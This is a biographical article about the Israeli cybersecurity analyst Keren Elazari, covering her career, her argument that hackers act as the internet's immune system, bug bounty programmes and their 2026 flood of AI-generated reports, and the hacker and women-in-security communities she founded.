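# Keren Elazari: Israeli security analyst, researcher and advocate for hackers

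## Who is Keren Elazari, and how did her career develop?

Keren Elazari (born 1981) is an Israeli cybersecurity analyst, writer and speaker, and a senior researcher at Tel Aviv University. Online she goes by k3r3n3. She is best known outside the security trade for a 2014 TED talk in which she called hackers the immune system of the internet. She started BSidesTLV, a hacker conference in Tel Aviv, and Leading Cyber Ladies, a professional network for women in security.

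Elazari uses "hacker" more broadly than newspapers, which mostly use it for computer criminals. She means a person who explores how technology works and where it breaks, whatever the motive. In MIT Technology Review's *Keren Elazari on the importance of hackers* (2019), she said that organised crime took up the internet in the 1990s and that the people involved "should be called cybercriminals" even if they have a hacker's skills. Hackers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, in a device or in its set-up that let someone do what the owner did not intend. A web camera that leaves the factory with the password 1234 has a simple vulnerability, because anyone who tries that password can take it over. Elazari calls a person who finds such flaws so that somebody will fix them a friendly hacker.

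The "analyst" in her job title means an industry analyst, someone who studies a technology market and publishes assessments of it for buyers, vendors and investors. The work is closer to market research than to analyzing computer viruses.

### Chat rooms, a film and the army

Elazari grew up in Tel Aviv, where she read encyclopedia volumes for fun, as she told New America's *A Human To Know* (2017). Her school had a robotics lab and a library computer, which she was using at ten or eleven, she recalled in a podcast interview with the chip maker Intel in late 2021. The internet reached the Israeli public around 1993. She begged her parents for her own computer, worked out how to make the modem dial the right server, and found chat rooms for people who liked technology. She learned English by typing to strangers there, who didn't know she was a 13-year-old girl.

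Some of the pages she wanted to read were behind passwords, and getting past the passwords became a hobby. She told Intel that it never occurred to her at the time that this might be illegal or wrong. According to *Women in Information Security*, by the security writer Kim Crawley, the chat rooms ran on IRC (Internet Relay Chat, a text-only system that long predates social media), and Elazari met the first hackers she knew there.

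In 1995 Elazari saw *Hackers*, a Hollywood film about high-school students who expose a corporate crime and prevent an ecological disaster. Angelina Jolie plays Acid Burn, the best hacker among them. Elazari often mentions the film in interviews. She told Crawley that it had shown her "a hacker could be a hero and she could be a girl".

Around 1999 or 2000, between school and the army, Elazari volunteered at a hacker convention in Tel Aviv. She remembers about 300 men there and one other woman, who ran the event. A few weeks later the army called her up, as it does most Israelis at 18. When an officer asked for her story on draft day, she said she wanted to be a hacker. He sent her to the Communication Security Department of the military intelligence branch. Communications security means keeping outsiders from reading or disrupting an army's own messages and networks.

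By her own account, she had been much better at finding weaknesses in systems than at building secure ones, and the department made her practise both. Security people call these roles the red team, which attacks a system to test it, and the blue team, which defends it. She also found that the army treated women more or less equally, though she was often the only woman in the room. She has recommended military service as a way into the profession in Israel.

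Executive Speakers Bureau's *Keren Elazari*, a booking agency's biography, credits her with a decade in military intelligence, part of it as a cybersecurity officer. Fortinet's *Keren Elazari*, a conference profile from a security vendor, has her as an officer there for "years". The decade includes reserve duty, which Israelis do in stretches alongside civilian jobs. Elazari told Crawley that she had been a reservist for many years. Her military service therefore overlapped with her civilian career.

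Nearly everything known about these early years comes from Elazari herself. The interviews are years apart and agree on the main points, which makes her account somewhat more credible, but nobody else in them confirms what she says happened on draft day or describes her work in the department.

### Security firms, a certificate and two degrees

Almost all of her biographies date the start of her career to 2000 and use the same sentence to say that she has worked with leading Israeli security firms, government organisations, "Big 4" firms (the four largest accounting and consulting groups) and Fortune 500 companies. IAPP's *Keren Elazari*, a profile from an association of privacy professionals, identifies two of these organisations as AT&T, the American telephone company, and PwC, one of the Big 4. Robinson Speakers, a lecture agency, adds Verint Systems, which sold surveillance and call-centre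 software, and the Israel Defense Forces.

Elazari was drafted into the military in about 2000, so the "since 2000" in her biographies seems to include her military service as her first job. Her commercial work probably began some years later. None of the biographies gives a job title, department or year for AT&T, PwC or Verint. They always use the phrase "worked with", which could describe a staff post or a short consulting contract.

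The next firm date is 2007, when Elazari became a Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), according to GSpeakers' *Keren Elazari*. ISC2, a non-profit membership body, awards the certificate to people who pass a long examination and can document several years of paid security work. The examination covers the whole field at moderate depth, including cryptography, network design, risk management, law and the physical protection of buildings. Employers treat the certificate as a sign that someone can run a security programme or advise on one, but it does not test the ability to break into systems. Because of the experience requirement, a certificate in 2007 implies that Elazari was doing paid security work by the first half of that decade.

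Elazari has a bachelor's degree in the history and philosophy of science and a master's in security studies, both from Tel Aviv University. She took the master's through the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, where she studied how cyber warfare affects global politics and national security. She seems to have finished the degree around the mid-2010s, since a Robinson Speakers text from about 2014 describes her as an "M.A research fellow", while Tel Aviv University's *Keren Elazari*, a staff profile written after her TED talk, lists it as complete. No biography mentions a doctorate.

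Elazari gained her technical knowledge from chat rooms, the army and work, while her academic training was in the humanities and the study of war. That mixture fits her later work, which was largely explaining hackers to non-hackers.

### Singularity University

In 2012, before she spoke at TED, Elazari was a teaching fellow for security at Singularity University in California. It runs short courses and conferences for executives and entrepreneurs on technologies that its founders expect to improve exponentially, such as artificial intelligence, robotics and biotechnology. Despite its name, it does not grant accredited degrees.

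Elazari's biographies describe Singularity University as a private think tank but disagree about who founded it. Tel Aviv University's biography lists Google and NASA as co-founders and sponsors. The Robinson Speakers biography is more accurate, listing the futurist Ray Kurzweil as founder and Google and NASA as supporters. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley, with early money from Google.

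Elazari remained associated with Singularity after her fellowship. RSA Conference's *Keren Elazari*, a speaker page for the February 2017 edition of one of the industry's largest trade shows, lists her as visiting faculty at Singularity, as does Harry Walker Agency's *Keren Elazari*, from about 2020. Coursalytics' *Keren Elazari*, an entry in a catalogue of executive courses, lists her subjects under the Singularity name, including the future of cybersecurity, activism by hackers, the use of friendly hackers to make organisations more resilient, and biohacking (experiments with implants and other technology in the human body). There is no record of how many courses she taught or to whom.

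### The Tel Aviv University centre

Her longest-standing affiliation is with the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center at Tel Aviv University. The university launched the centre in September 2014, six months after her TED talk, with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu present. In its announcement, Tel Aviv University (2014) promised collaboration with Israel's National Cyber Bureau. In a later conference booklet, Tel Aviv University (2023) described the centre as a joint initiative with the National Cyber Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, with more than 50 faculty members and 200 researchers in fields ranging from computer science to law and the humanities.

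Much of the centre's work is funding research. Tel Aviv University's *About Us* reports that it has given $8 million to 95 projects since 2014, an average of roughly $84,000 each. About two thirds of the 250 researchers funded came from the exact sciences, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the rest from law, management, health and the social sciences.

Elazari's work belongs with the smaller group. She told Intel that she had held a research grant at Tel Aviv University to study bug bounty programmes, which are standing offers from organisations to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities under set rules. The centre has a project on this subject, *What's the Value of Bug Bounty Programs?*, which it describes as an exploratory study towards an economic model.

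Although Elazari is a senior researcher, no peer-reviewed paper by her has been found. She told Crawley that she wrote academic papers as well as journalism, but didn't name any. Tel Aviv University's *Publications* has six entries for the centre in 2025, none of them hers. The VIAF library record *Elazari, Keren* lists two titles, neither of them an academic publication. *Women in Tech* (2016) is a career guide to which she contributed a chapter about her own story. The other is a Polish text whose title means "How to survive a cyberwar?", probably a translation of an article she wrote for *Scientific American* in 2015.

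Elazari told Crawley that engineers sometimes ask her where her code and her CVEs are. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and people who hunt for flaws collect them much as scientists collect papers. She said she doesn't do that kind of research. She has the title of researcher because of her university affiliation, and she studies the economics and business of working with hackers. She was more direct in *Cyber security*, a 2018 interview with SIX, the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange, where she called herself "a former hacker" who had spent the previous two years travelling as an unofficial ambassador for the people who do the daily work of finding flaws.

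In July 2026, *Top 10* (2026), a list of cybersecurity influencers in the trade publication Cyber Magazine, still gave Tel Aviv University as Elazari's institution.

### Analyst, adviser and teacher

Elazari became an industry analyst in 2013, when she began covering new security technologies for GigaOm Research, which sold reports and was part of the American technology news site GigaOm. The reports GigaOm lists for that year included quarterly reviews of the cloud computing market, a survey of IT departments' views on the cloud, and an analysis of Amazon's annual cloud conference. Elazari's own reports are harder to trace because her biographies give their subject but not their titles. No biography of her mentions Gartner, the largest analyst firm, and a search found no first-hand source linking her to it.

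It is unclear when Elazari's work for GigaOm ended. The original company ran out of money and closed in March 2015, and a new owner revived the name later that year. Executive Speakers Bureau still has "Industry analyst with GIGAOM Research" at the top of its page, but this is probably outdated. The recent biography below it does not mention the firm, and the Harry Walker Agency and Fortinet, both writing in 2020 or later, call her an independent strategic analyst and adviser.

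Around the end of 2017, Elazari told Crawley that she made her living from three lines of work. She wrote for magazines and newspapers, including *Wired*, *Scientific American* and the *Financial Times*. She advised large multinational companies on strategy. She also advised security start-ups, usually before they had a product manager, on product positioning, which meant working out what their product did that others did not and which customers needed it. According to IAPP, she has also advised private investment funds.

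Her website, *Tap Into The Hacker Mindset*, displays the logos of a dozen clients. They include the technology vendors VMware, Akamai, IBM, Intel, Intuit and Amadeus, the financial companies Mastercard, UBS and Fidelity, and the Israeli investment platform OurCrowd. The site doesn't describe the work she did for them, some of which may have been lectures. Executive Speakers Bureau lists Mastercard among the organisations for which she has given keynotes, and Intel was on a list of speaking engagements that she gave to Crawley. Lecturing is a substantial business in itself, with an advertised fee of $20,000 to $30,000 for an appearance in person. She is independent in the sense that she is self-employed, but some of the companies whose market she comments on are also her customers.

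Elazari later began teaching at a second Israeli university, Reichman University, a private institution in Herzliya, north of Tel Aviv. In the Intel interview, she announced a course there for the following year, which she had designed for master's students in management and law. It was to cover new security regulation, the security side of moving a business online, how an organisation can take reports from hackers, and the security decisions people now make at home. Utopia Festival's speaker profile, *Keren Elazari*, has since listed her as a Reichman faculty member.

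In August 2017, Forbes Israel ranked Elazari 22nd among the country's 50 most influential women, according to *TAU Influencers Make Prestigious List* (2017), published by her university, Tel Aviv University. She also appeared on the magazine's cover that year. New America, a Washington think tank, called her the first hacker to do so.

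## Why does she say that society needs hackers?

Elazari made her case for hackers in March 2014 in a TED talk of about 16 minutes, *Hackers: the Internet's immune system*. It had 1.2 million views by April 2015, according to the author's note to *How Cybersecurity Became Your Problem*, a Scientific American article in which she took the argument further. By January 2020 the talk had 2.59 million views.

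Elazari argues that hackers, because they like breaking things, find weaknesses that makers of technology overlook. When they expose one, whoever is responsible has to repair it. In that way, she says, hackers may act as an immune system for the information age. She also acknowledged to the audience that "sometimes they make us sick," and said that fraud, malware and identity theft cost billions of dollars a year. But she thought that fighting all hackers would mean taking on a power nobody can control, and would stifle innovation and restrict knowledge.

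That last step is the weakest. Hardly anyone proposes to fight all hackers, and the practical dispute is over which conduct to punish. The talk also has no example of a crackdown that held back an invention.

### A cash machine, a router and a Facebook page

Elazari opened with Barnaby Jack, a security researcher who made cash machines throw out banknotes on stage in 2010. He could easily have become a career criminal, she said, but he chose to show his research because he believed demonstrating a threat can spark a solution. According to iTnews' *Australian researcher uses flaws to force ATMs to spit out cash*, Jack had bought his two machines on the internet and used one attack that needed physical access and another that worked remotely. He had studied machines from four manufacturers and said he had found a way to the cash in every one.

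Elazari didn't mention that Jack had planned to give his talk in 2009. Legal issues stopped him, according to eWeek, and there was also concern that the makers would not have fixes ready. The makers got an extra year before the public saw the attack. When the security firm Rapid7 later found new flaws in cash machines, one of its researchers credited Jack with working out the process that the firm was following with makers and banks. In this process, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes it after the maker has had time to fix it. Jack's demonstration got the attention, but the private warning probably also helped get the flaws fixed.

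Elazari's next example was Kyle Lovett, another security researcher, who discovered that anyone on the internet could download documents from hard drives attached to certain wireless routers without a password. He privately warned the manufacturer, which ignored him. About two months before the TED talk, a group of hackers used the flaw to get into people's files. They stole nothing, Elazari said, and left a note explaining the problem and how to fix it. She acknowledged that they had broken the law but said they had also forced the company to repair its product.

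She discussed the episode as an example of full disclosure, which means making a vulnerability public, often to force the product's maker to act. She called the practice controversial but did not explain why. Criminals learn about a published flaw at the same time as customers, and if no fix exists yet, they can exploit it before one is released. The group that left the notes also went further than full disclosure requires by opening the files of people who had never agreed to take part. Those people were lucky, because another group with the same knowledge could have copied everything without telling them.

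Her third case is Khalil, a Palestinian hacker from the West Bank who found a serious privacy flaw at Facebook and tried to report it through the company's bug bounty programme. After a misunderstanding, Facebook did not acknowledge the report, and he then used the flaw to post on Mark Zuckerberg's page. Facebook fixed the bug but refused him the reward because he hadn't reported it properly, so other hackers raised more than $13,000 for him. Elazari concluded that even a company founded by hackers has a complicated relationship with them, and that more conservative organisations would need time to adapt. Facebook's refusal also has some justification, because paying people for demonstrating flaws on other users' pages would encourage more of it.

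### Hackers as a political force

About half of the talk deals mostly with activism rather than finding flaws. In early 2008 the Church of Scientology tried to remove leaked videos from websites. Anonymous, until then an internet subculture known for cat pictures and trolling, responded with cyberattacks, pranks and street protests from Tel Aviv to Adelaide. Elazari compared the movement to Robin Hood, but redistributing attention instead of money. She said she could not justify its illegal means, but that the ideas it fought for mattered to everyone.

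Telecomix, a group of hackers, is a more sympathetic example. In January 2011 President Hosni Mubarak tried to put down the revolution in Cairo by cutting Egypt's internet connection overnight. Telecomix had already been helping Egyptians get round censorship with methods such as Morse code and amateur radio. After the shutdown, it found European internet providers that still had 20-year-old dial-up equipment and opened 300 telephone lines for Egyptians, one of whom used the service to download an episode of a sitcom. When Syria's internet was cut a year later, the group had lines ready.

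Three hundred lines could not replace the internet for a country of about 80 million people, but they could let some people get news out. In Elazari's account, nobody had to break into anything to provide them. Telecomix is therefore an example of what technical skill can do for people under a hostile government, but it is little help in deciding whether outsiders should probe a company's systems without permission.

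Elazari herself gave a counterexample. The Syrian Electronic Army, hackers who supported President Bashar al-Assad, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely announced that an attack on the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell and many people lost money. "One man's hero can be another's villain," she said. The Syrian group used the same kind of power as Anonymous, but for the other side.

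She ended this part of the talk with a story about General Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service. Two years earlier, she had seen him in jeans and a T-shirt, trying to recruit at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. When he told the audience that it had the talent the nation needed, hackers at the back replied, "Then stop arresting us." Elazari took this as evidence that governments condemn hacking while relying on it. She added that hackers were perhaps the only people still able to challenge overreaching governments and data-hoarding companies on their own ground. This last claim is about political power, and someone could reject it while accepting everything she says about routers.

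### Does the comparison with an immune system hold?

An immune system works for the body it belongs to, but hackers have careers, politics and finances of their own. The comparison also leaves unclear which hackers it covers. Gizmodo's *Should We Think of Hackers as the Internet's Immune System?* took Elazari to mean all hackers, because even the bad ones expose flaws that somebody then has to fix. The talk allows that reading, but it makes the claim hard to defend, since the same reasoning would imply that burglars are good for locks.

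Over the following years Elazari narrowed the claim. In Scientific American in 2015, she used the phrase "distributed immune system" for communities of public and private security professionals that share information about malware, threats and vulnerabilities. She also compared cybersecurity to public health. Disease-control agencies can't stop an epidemic unless people wash their hands and get vaccinated, and governments likewise can't secure networks that mostly belong to multinational companies. People have to update their software and protect their accounts, and customers have to demand safer products.

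In the article, Elazari also explains more specifically why she distrusts a defence run by governments. Some agencies protect the public's computers, while others, such as the NSA, collect flaws for spying and benefit when those flaws go unfixed. She cited a report that the NSA spent two and a half times as much on offensive cyber research as on defence. Heartbleed is her example of a flaw that outsiders caught. This programming error in widely used encryption software exposed passwords and encryption keys, and it went unnoticed for two years until two separate teams found it, one led by a Google researcher and the other at a Finnish company. Both teams were paid professionals, so Heartbleed supports her case for spreading the work among many people better than it supports the case for the lone hacker.

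By 2017 she thought she was winning the argument. She told New America she was proud that many people had come to see friendly hackers as a necessary part of the world. In May 2018 she gave a 50-minute talk at THOTCON, a hacker conference, with the title now a question, *Hackers: Still the Internet's Immune System?* Its abstract covers both friendly and malicious hackers, and mentions medical devices, self-driving cars, and the manipulation of political campaigns and markets. In her 2019 interview with MIT Technology Review, she described the immune system as friendly hackers who have a legal way to report what they find.

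In Silicon Republic's *This friendly hacker is defending our digital immune system* (2022), she changed the image and compared friendly hackers to the helpful bacteria in the human body. This comparison fits better because gut bacteria live for their own sake and happen to do their host good, and Elazari said much the same of hackers, who may not coordinate but have a positive effect overall. She also said she avoids the terms "white hat" and "black hat" for well-meaning and criminal hackers because the reality "is more like 50 shades of grey".

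Whether hackers have a positive effect overall is a question of fact, and she has mostly answered it with examples. Perakslis (2021) added a strong one in *We Should Agree That Hackers Are the Immune System of the Internet*. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world and badly disrupted British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a hacker and security researcher, slowed the spread with a "kill switch" he found in the malicious code. Hutchins also fits the 50 shades of grey, since he later pleaded guilty to writing banking malware when he was younger.

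*Hackers* (Call, 2015), a post about the TED talk on the blog of the security vendor DigiCert, quotes the researcher Jeremiah Grossman, who said that writing laws to "only target the bad guys" was very tricky. Elazari had made a similar complaint about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, and the Obama administration's plans to change it. Many researchers feared that the law defined hacking so broadly that clicking on a link to leaked material might count as trafficking in stolen goods. She argued that criminalizing independent research would harm everyone and do little to stop criminals driven by profit or ideology. She pointed to the Netherlands as a better model, where the national cybersecurity centre let hackers report flaws without risk of legal reprisals.

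### How a bug bounty works

Giving friendly hackers a legal way to report flaws answers much of the objection that they break the law, because the system's owner has given permission in advance. The simplest way is a contact address, which Elazari recommends publishing in security.txt, a small file on an organisation's website that lists whom to contact about a flaw. She recommends ISO 29147, the international standard for coordinated disclosure, for the reporting procedure. Neither requires anyone to pay for reports. She also said that American regulators had begun to expect companies to give hackers a way to report flaws as part of reasonable security.

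A bug bounty programme adds a reward. Netscape, an early browser company, started the first one in 1995, according to her Scientific American article. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an academic study of when such programmes pay off, lists when large companies started theirs, including Facebook's owner Meta in 2011, Verizon in 2014 and Intel in 2017, while Walt Disney had none.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles security flaws reported by outside researchers. Google's security engineers judge each report's quality and the flaw's severity and likely impact, then pass any real problems to the relevant product teams. One report can lead to several bugs, but most lead to none, and the engineers merge duplicates. A published table gives the maximum reward for each type of flaw. Reviewers set the sum, adding bonuses or making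 deductions for factors such as the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could use the flaw. In 2023 Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries.

Some companies offer rewards other than money. In 2019 Elazari told MIT Technology Review that United Airlines rewarded hackers with air miles and that some had earned millions of them. Tesla gave its best contributors a "challenge coin", similar to a medal, of which only 20 existed. Microsoft once hired a Las Vegas club and a famous DJ for a party open only to successful bug hunters. She thinks that this kind of status, along with public rankings of hackers, is one reason the programmes work. She also praised Hack the Pentagon, in which the US Department of Defense invited hackers to test its websites, as proof that the idea had spread beyond Silicon Valley. Smaller organisations can use intermediaries such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd,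 which run programmes for clients and supply the hackers.

In Silicon Republic, Elazari responded to some managers' worry that a bounty invites attacks by saying that cybercriminals do not wait for an invitation. She added that bounty programmes help companies find talented people who never went to university, and let young hackers earn money and credit under their own names, which she could not do in the 1990s.

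### What bounties are worth

The outline of Elazari's research project at Tel Aviv University defines the value of bug bounties broadly. A bounty might help a company find bugs more cheaply, recruit staff, improve its reputation or lower its insurance premium, and it might influence how the company develops its products. Her most practical finding is that bounties suit products that are already open to the public, such as websites, mobile apps and the systems in cars. Attackers can already reach these products, so inviting friendly hackers adds little risk.

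She told Intel that the programmes were often very efficient, judging by the number and seriousness of the flaws found for the money paid out. She gave no figures, however, so it is hard to tell how far the result depends on which companies she looked at.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, had better data. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main programme, which had barely changed since 2013, and roughly tripled them for the most serious flaws. The researchers compared bugs reported before and after the change, using 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024, and also looked at Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same. The number of high-value bugs rose, with some coming from experienced hunters who turned to more important targets and others from skilled newcomers. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October,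 which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the money. Still, the study supports Elazari's conclusion from Khalil's case that incentives influence what hackers do with their skills.

A more basic criticism is that bounties make companies lazy. An article carried by Americans for BGU, a support group for Israel's Ben-Gurion University, calls this a "cobra effect", after the story of a reward for dead cobras that led people to breed them. Outside bug hunters cost much less than permanent security staff, so a company can release careless code and let others find the mistakes. Elazari partly answers this criticism in a 2015 piece, where she wrote that companies should build security in at the design stage. A bounty programme doesn't make them do so, though paying well for each flaw gives a company some reason to ship fewer.

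### Too many reports

In 2026 bug-bounty programmes ran into a problem that Elazari had not anticipated in her argument. AI tools made it easy to produce plausible-looking reports, but people still had to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that he would close its programme on January 31. It had been a success for years. According to The Stack, it had turned up about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019 and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. But Stenberg found that many newer reports took a lot of work to disprove.

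Much larger organisations followed. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April. HackerOne also paused the Internet Bug Bounty because the people receiving the reports could not sort and fix flaws fast enough (Privacy Guides, 2026, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*). In July GitHub split its programme into public and private ones (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple limited the number of open reports (Ticong, August 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In October Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme, at least temporarily (Keverenge,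 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

Most of these organisations still want outside help. In a November interview, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, was still arguing that human hackers do some things better than AI (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). But caps and private programmes tend to favour people with a track record. Elazari valued bounties partly because an unknown teenager could take part, and such newcomers will probably find it harder to be heard.

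## What has she built for hackers and for women in security?

Unknown hackers can be heard through bug bounties or conferences, and Elazari was organising conferences long before she studied bounties. In 2004, when she was in her early twenties, she and Neora Shem-Shaul, a veteran Israeli hacker and programmer, put on Y2hack4, the second Israeli hacker conference.

### Y2hack4 and its forerunner

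Shem-Shaul had organised the first one in Tel Aviv in spring 2000. Elazari almost certainly volunteered there before the army, because the date fits and she remembers a woman running it. Copans (2000), in *Hackers meet to spot feds*, reported that about 350 people attended and that members of parliament had wanted the event stopped. The police considered a ban until the attorney general, Elyakim Rubinstein, let it go ahead. Israeli companies had offered websites for the participants to attack, but the police prevented the organisers from publishing a list of vulnerable ones.

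Michael Eitan, a former science minister, told the hackers to use their talents legally, according to JTA's *Hackers in Israel we can protect the net*. Many participants replied, in effect, that the authorities should stop hunting them and start listening. Elazari argued much the same at TED 14 years later, so at least part of her argument was already common among Israeli hackers when she first met them in person.

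Much less is on record about the 2004 conference, including how many people came and how she and Shem-Shaul divided the work.

### How a BSides conference works

Elazari's next conference was part of BSides, a worldwide series of security conferences that local volunteers organise. According to Security BSides, the series began in 2009 after Black Hat, a large commercial conference in Las Vegas, turned down a number of good speakers for lack of space and time. Some of those speakers and their friends held their own two-day event in a house in the city during Black Hat. Security BSides reports that about 650 people came to the Las Vegas event the following year, and that volunteers held smaller ones in ten other places, including Berlin and Boston. By May 2024 there had been 960 BSides events in 63 countries.

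Commercial conferences often sell speaking slots to sponsors, whose staff also scan visitors' badges to collect names for sales calls. Security BSides' *BSides Organizer Guidelines* rule out both practices. A sponsor who wants to speak has to submit a proposal through the same open call as everyone else. Organisers may not sell or share the list of participants, and they should avoid badge barcodes. Tickets have to be cheap, with discounts for students and people out of work. Sponsors can still have a banner or a table for giveaways.

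A small non-profit company in California owns the BSides name and manages the web domains, but each local team is responsible for its own programme and money. Events are named after a city or town, never a country, so the Israeli one is called BSidesTLV, after the usual abbreviation for Tel Aviv.

### BSidesTLV

The first BSidesTLV ran from one o'clock until half past eight on 22 June 2016 in an auditorium at Tel Aviv University, according to the university's timetable (2016). *Keren Elazari keynote speaker*, a biography from the speaker agency GSpeakers, dates the conference to 2015. That is probably a mistake, since the university's *BSides TLV* (2017) describes the 2017 edition as the second, and the organisers counted 2026 as the eleventh.

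BSidesTLV has been part of Cyber Week, Tel Aviv University's annual security conference, from the start. Elazari's research centre runs Cyber Week with the National Cyber Directorate, the foreign ministry and others, according to the university's *Cyber Week* (2026). In 2016 the main speakers included Israel's justice minister and the American deputy secretary of homeland security. *Cyberweek brings top Internet security experts to TAU* (2016), a university report, describes BSidesTLV as much more informal, with discussion centred on ethical hacking. The star guest was Chris Roberts, an American hacker with a blue beard and a kilt. Several airlines had refused to carry him after he allegedly took control of a plane he was travelling on.

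Sixteen years after the police had considered banning a hacker convention, hackers were meeting during Cyber Week, which the Prime Minister's Office helped to organise. Official attitudes had clearly changed, but it is hard to say how much Elazari contributed, because Israel had also developed a large security industry in the meantime. Under the BSides guidelines, organisers should stay independent and avoid joint events. BSidesTLV has its own call for talks, sponsors and registration, but its dates depend on Cyber Week. JNS's *CyberWeek 2025 highlights Israel’s role in global cybersecurity* (2025) reported that the 12-day war with Iran forced Cyber Week out of its usual summer slot that year. BSidesTLV moved as well, from June to 11 December.

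Elazari opened that edition. BSidesTLV's *Agenda* (2025) lists ten talks in the main hall, six of them about AI. One speaker, Simcha K, had run a standard code scanner on the video software FFmpeg and got more than 51,000 possible flaws, nearly all false alarms. Adding a language model to check the surrounding code cut the false alarms by up to 97% and uncovered two real vulnerabilities, one in FFmpeg and one in the database Redis. Another speaker, Ari Novick, analyzed malware hidden in pirated software. Its makers had used encryption badly, which let him and his colleagues recover 778,531 cryptocurrency wallet addresses from earlier campaigns.

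The day ended with prizes for the 54-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which teams solve hacking puzzles and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. The programme usually also includes workshops and "villages", side areas devoted to one subject. For 2026 the organisers planned villages on AI hacking, bug bounties and hardware.

Speakers at BSidesTLV can apply for slots of 45, 25 or 10 minutes. The *Call for Papers* (2026) particularly invites people who have never been on a stage and people the organisers have never heard of. Attendance is free. The conference doesn't pay speakers or normally cover their flights, so a newcomer from abroad needs savings or an employer to pay for the trip.

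In BSidesTLV's *Down the Rabbit Hole* (2026), the organisers first announced the 2026 edition, "Alice in AI Land", for 25 June. They later moved it to 11 November. Only the plans for that date are on record, while the conference's website has talks and photographs from December 2025.

### Is it the largest in Israel?

On her website, *Tap Into The Hacker Mindset*, Elazari describes BSidesTLV as Israel's largest security community event. The organisers' figures for its size vary widely. They promised speakers in 2026 an audience of nearly a thousand, and the hall holds up to 1,200. In March 2026 the BSidesTLV (2026) home page listed more than 1,700 participants, while the later *Alice in AI Land* (BSidesTLV, 2026) lists "12k+" for each event.

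The last number can't be right, because all of Cyber Week had 4,500 participants in 2025, according to Tel Aviv University. Somebody probably meant 1.2k. The 1,700 could be registrations, or everyone who passed through during the day. BSides organisers warn one another that often more than half of the people who sign up for a free event don't come. Around a thousand people in the room seems a reasonable estimate.

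Its closest known rival is AppSec Israel, the local conference of OWASP, a non-profit for people who secure software. AppSec Israel's previous edition drew over 900 people, according to *Save the date! AppSecIL 2026* (Grossman, 2025). Cyber Week itself is several times bigger, but Elazari's claim is plausible if "community event" means one that volunteers run for other practitioners. However, the lead over AppSec Israel is small, and both attendance counts come from the organisers.

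### Leading Cyber Ladies

Elazari's other project began a year and a half before BSidesTLV. Hila Meller, then an executive at the European arm of the software company CA, suggested they hold a meetup for women in security. They planned it together and hosted it in Tel Aviv in January 2015, according to Leading Cyber Ladies. The speakers included the head of information security at the airline El Al and a leading prosecutor of digital crimes. In 2022, Elazari told NoCamels, an Israeli technology news site, that about 30 women came.

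They chose the word "leading" because many of the women already ran security departments or companies. Elazari said the women were "already really successful, but they are constantly tested and judged". At a typical meetup, women give talks about their work, practice public speaking and meet others in the field. Volunteers run the network, and membership is free. The founders decided not to allow sales pitches or let any single company sponsor an event.

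The Israeli chapter, the largest, holds meetups, finds mentors for young women, helps members study for professional certificates and runs capture-the-flag contests, which few women enter. Men can come too. Reut Menashe, who runs an incident response firm and joined in 2017, argued that change has to come from men as well because they manage most of the companies.

By 2022 the network had about 3,000 members, over 1,000 of them in Israel. Members do much of their talking in WhatsApp, Facebook and LinkedIn groups, so the total probably includes many people who seldom go to a meeting. Menashe said the network spread abroad partly because members invited women visiting Israel for conferences to come and speak. NoCamels listed chapters in New York, Canada, Britain and Japan. The network's own undated list includes Israel, the United States, Canada and Britain, but not Japan.

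It is unclear how active the network is now. Elazari still promotes it on her website, and BSidesTLV's *Team* page lists Menashe as the network's co-leader, but the latest dated account of its activities is from 2022.

### Founder or co-founder?

Elazari's website lists her as the founder of both BSidesTLV and Leading Cyber Ladies. "Co-founder" is more accurate for Leading Cyber Ladies, because the network's own history credits Meller with the idea and both Meller and Elazari with carrying it out. Menashe, listed as "Leading Cyber Ladies Founder" in BSidesTLV's *Team* (2021), helped to expand the network, but by her own account she joined two years after the first meetup.

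It is less clear whether Elazari founded BSidesTLV alone. She is listed as "founder" on the conference's team page, but as "co-founder" in its 2025 programme and by a British speaker agency. None of these sources names another founder. The volunteer team has included Menashe, who produces the conference, as well as Guy Barnhart-Magen, Elad Shuster, Omer Cohen and Roei Sherman, and some of them may have been there at the beginning. The BSides guidelines also advise against organising a conference alone, so "co-founder" is the safer description here too.

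### Women and the shortage of security staff

Elazari argues for bringing women into the profession on practical grounds as well as fairness. In her 2017 interview with New America, she named the industry's "massive talent gap" as one of the most significant threats to people's way of life. She said that employers need far more security experts than there are, and that trying to close the gap without encouraging women, who are 51% of the population, to join would be "setting ourselves up for failure".

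Elazari told NoCamels in 2022 that women made up about 28% of the cybersecurity industry. The article doesn't give a source for the figure, which is now four years old, so it is only a rough guide to 2026. At that share, every 100 security workers would include 28 women and 72 men. If enough women joined to match the men, and no men left, those 100 workers would become 144, an increase of 44%.

Elazari's conclusion is sensible, because employers have recruited mostly men for decades and are still short of workers. But "failure" is too strong, since they could also fill the gap with more men. A bigger difficulty is that many of the missing workers are experienced ones. In the same interview, she pointed out that nobody had more than ten years' experience in securing the "internet of things" (everyday devices with a network connection). New recruits of either sex would need years to become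 experts in it.

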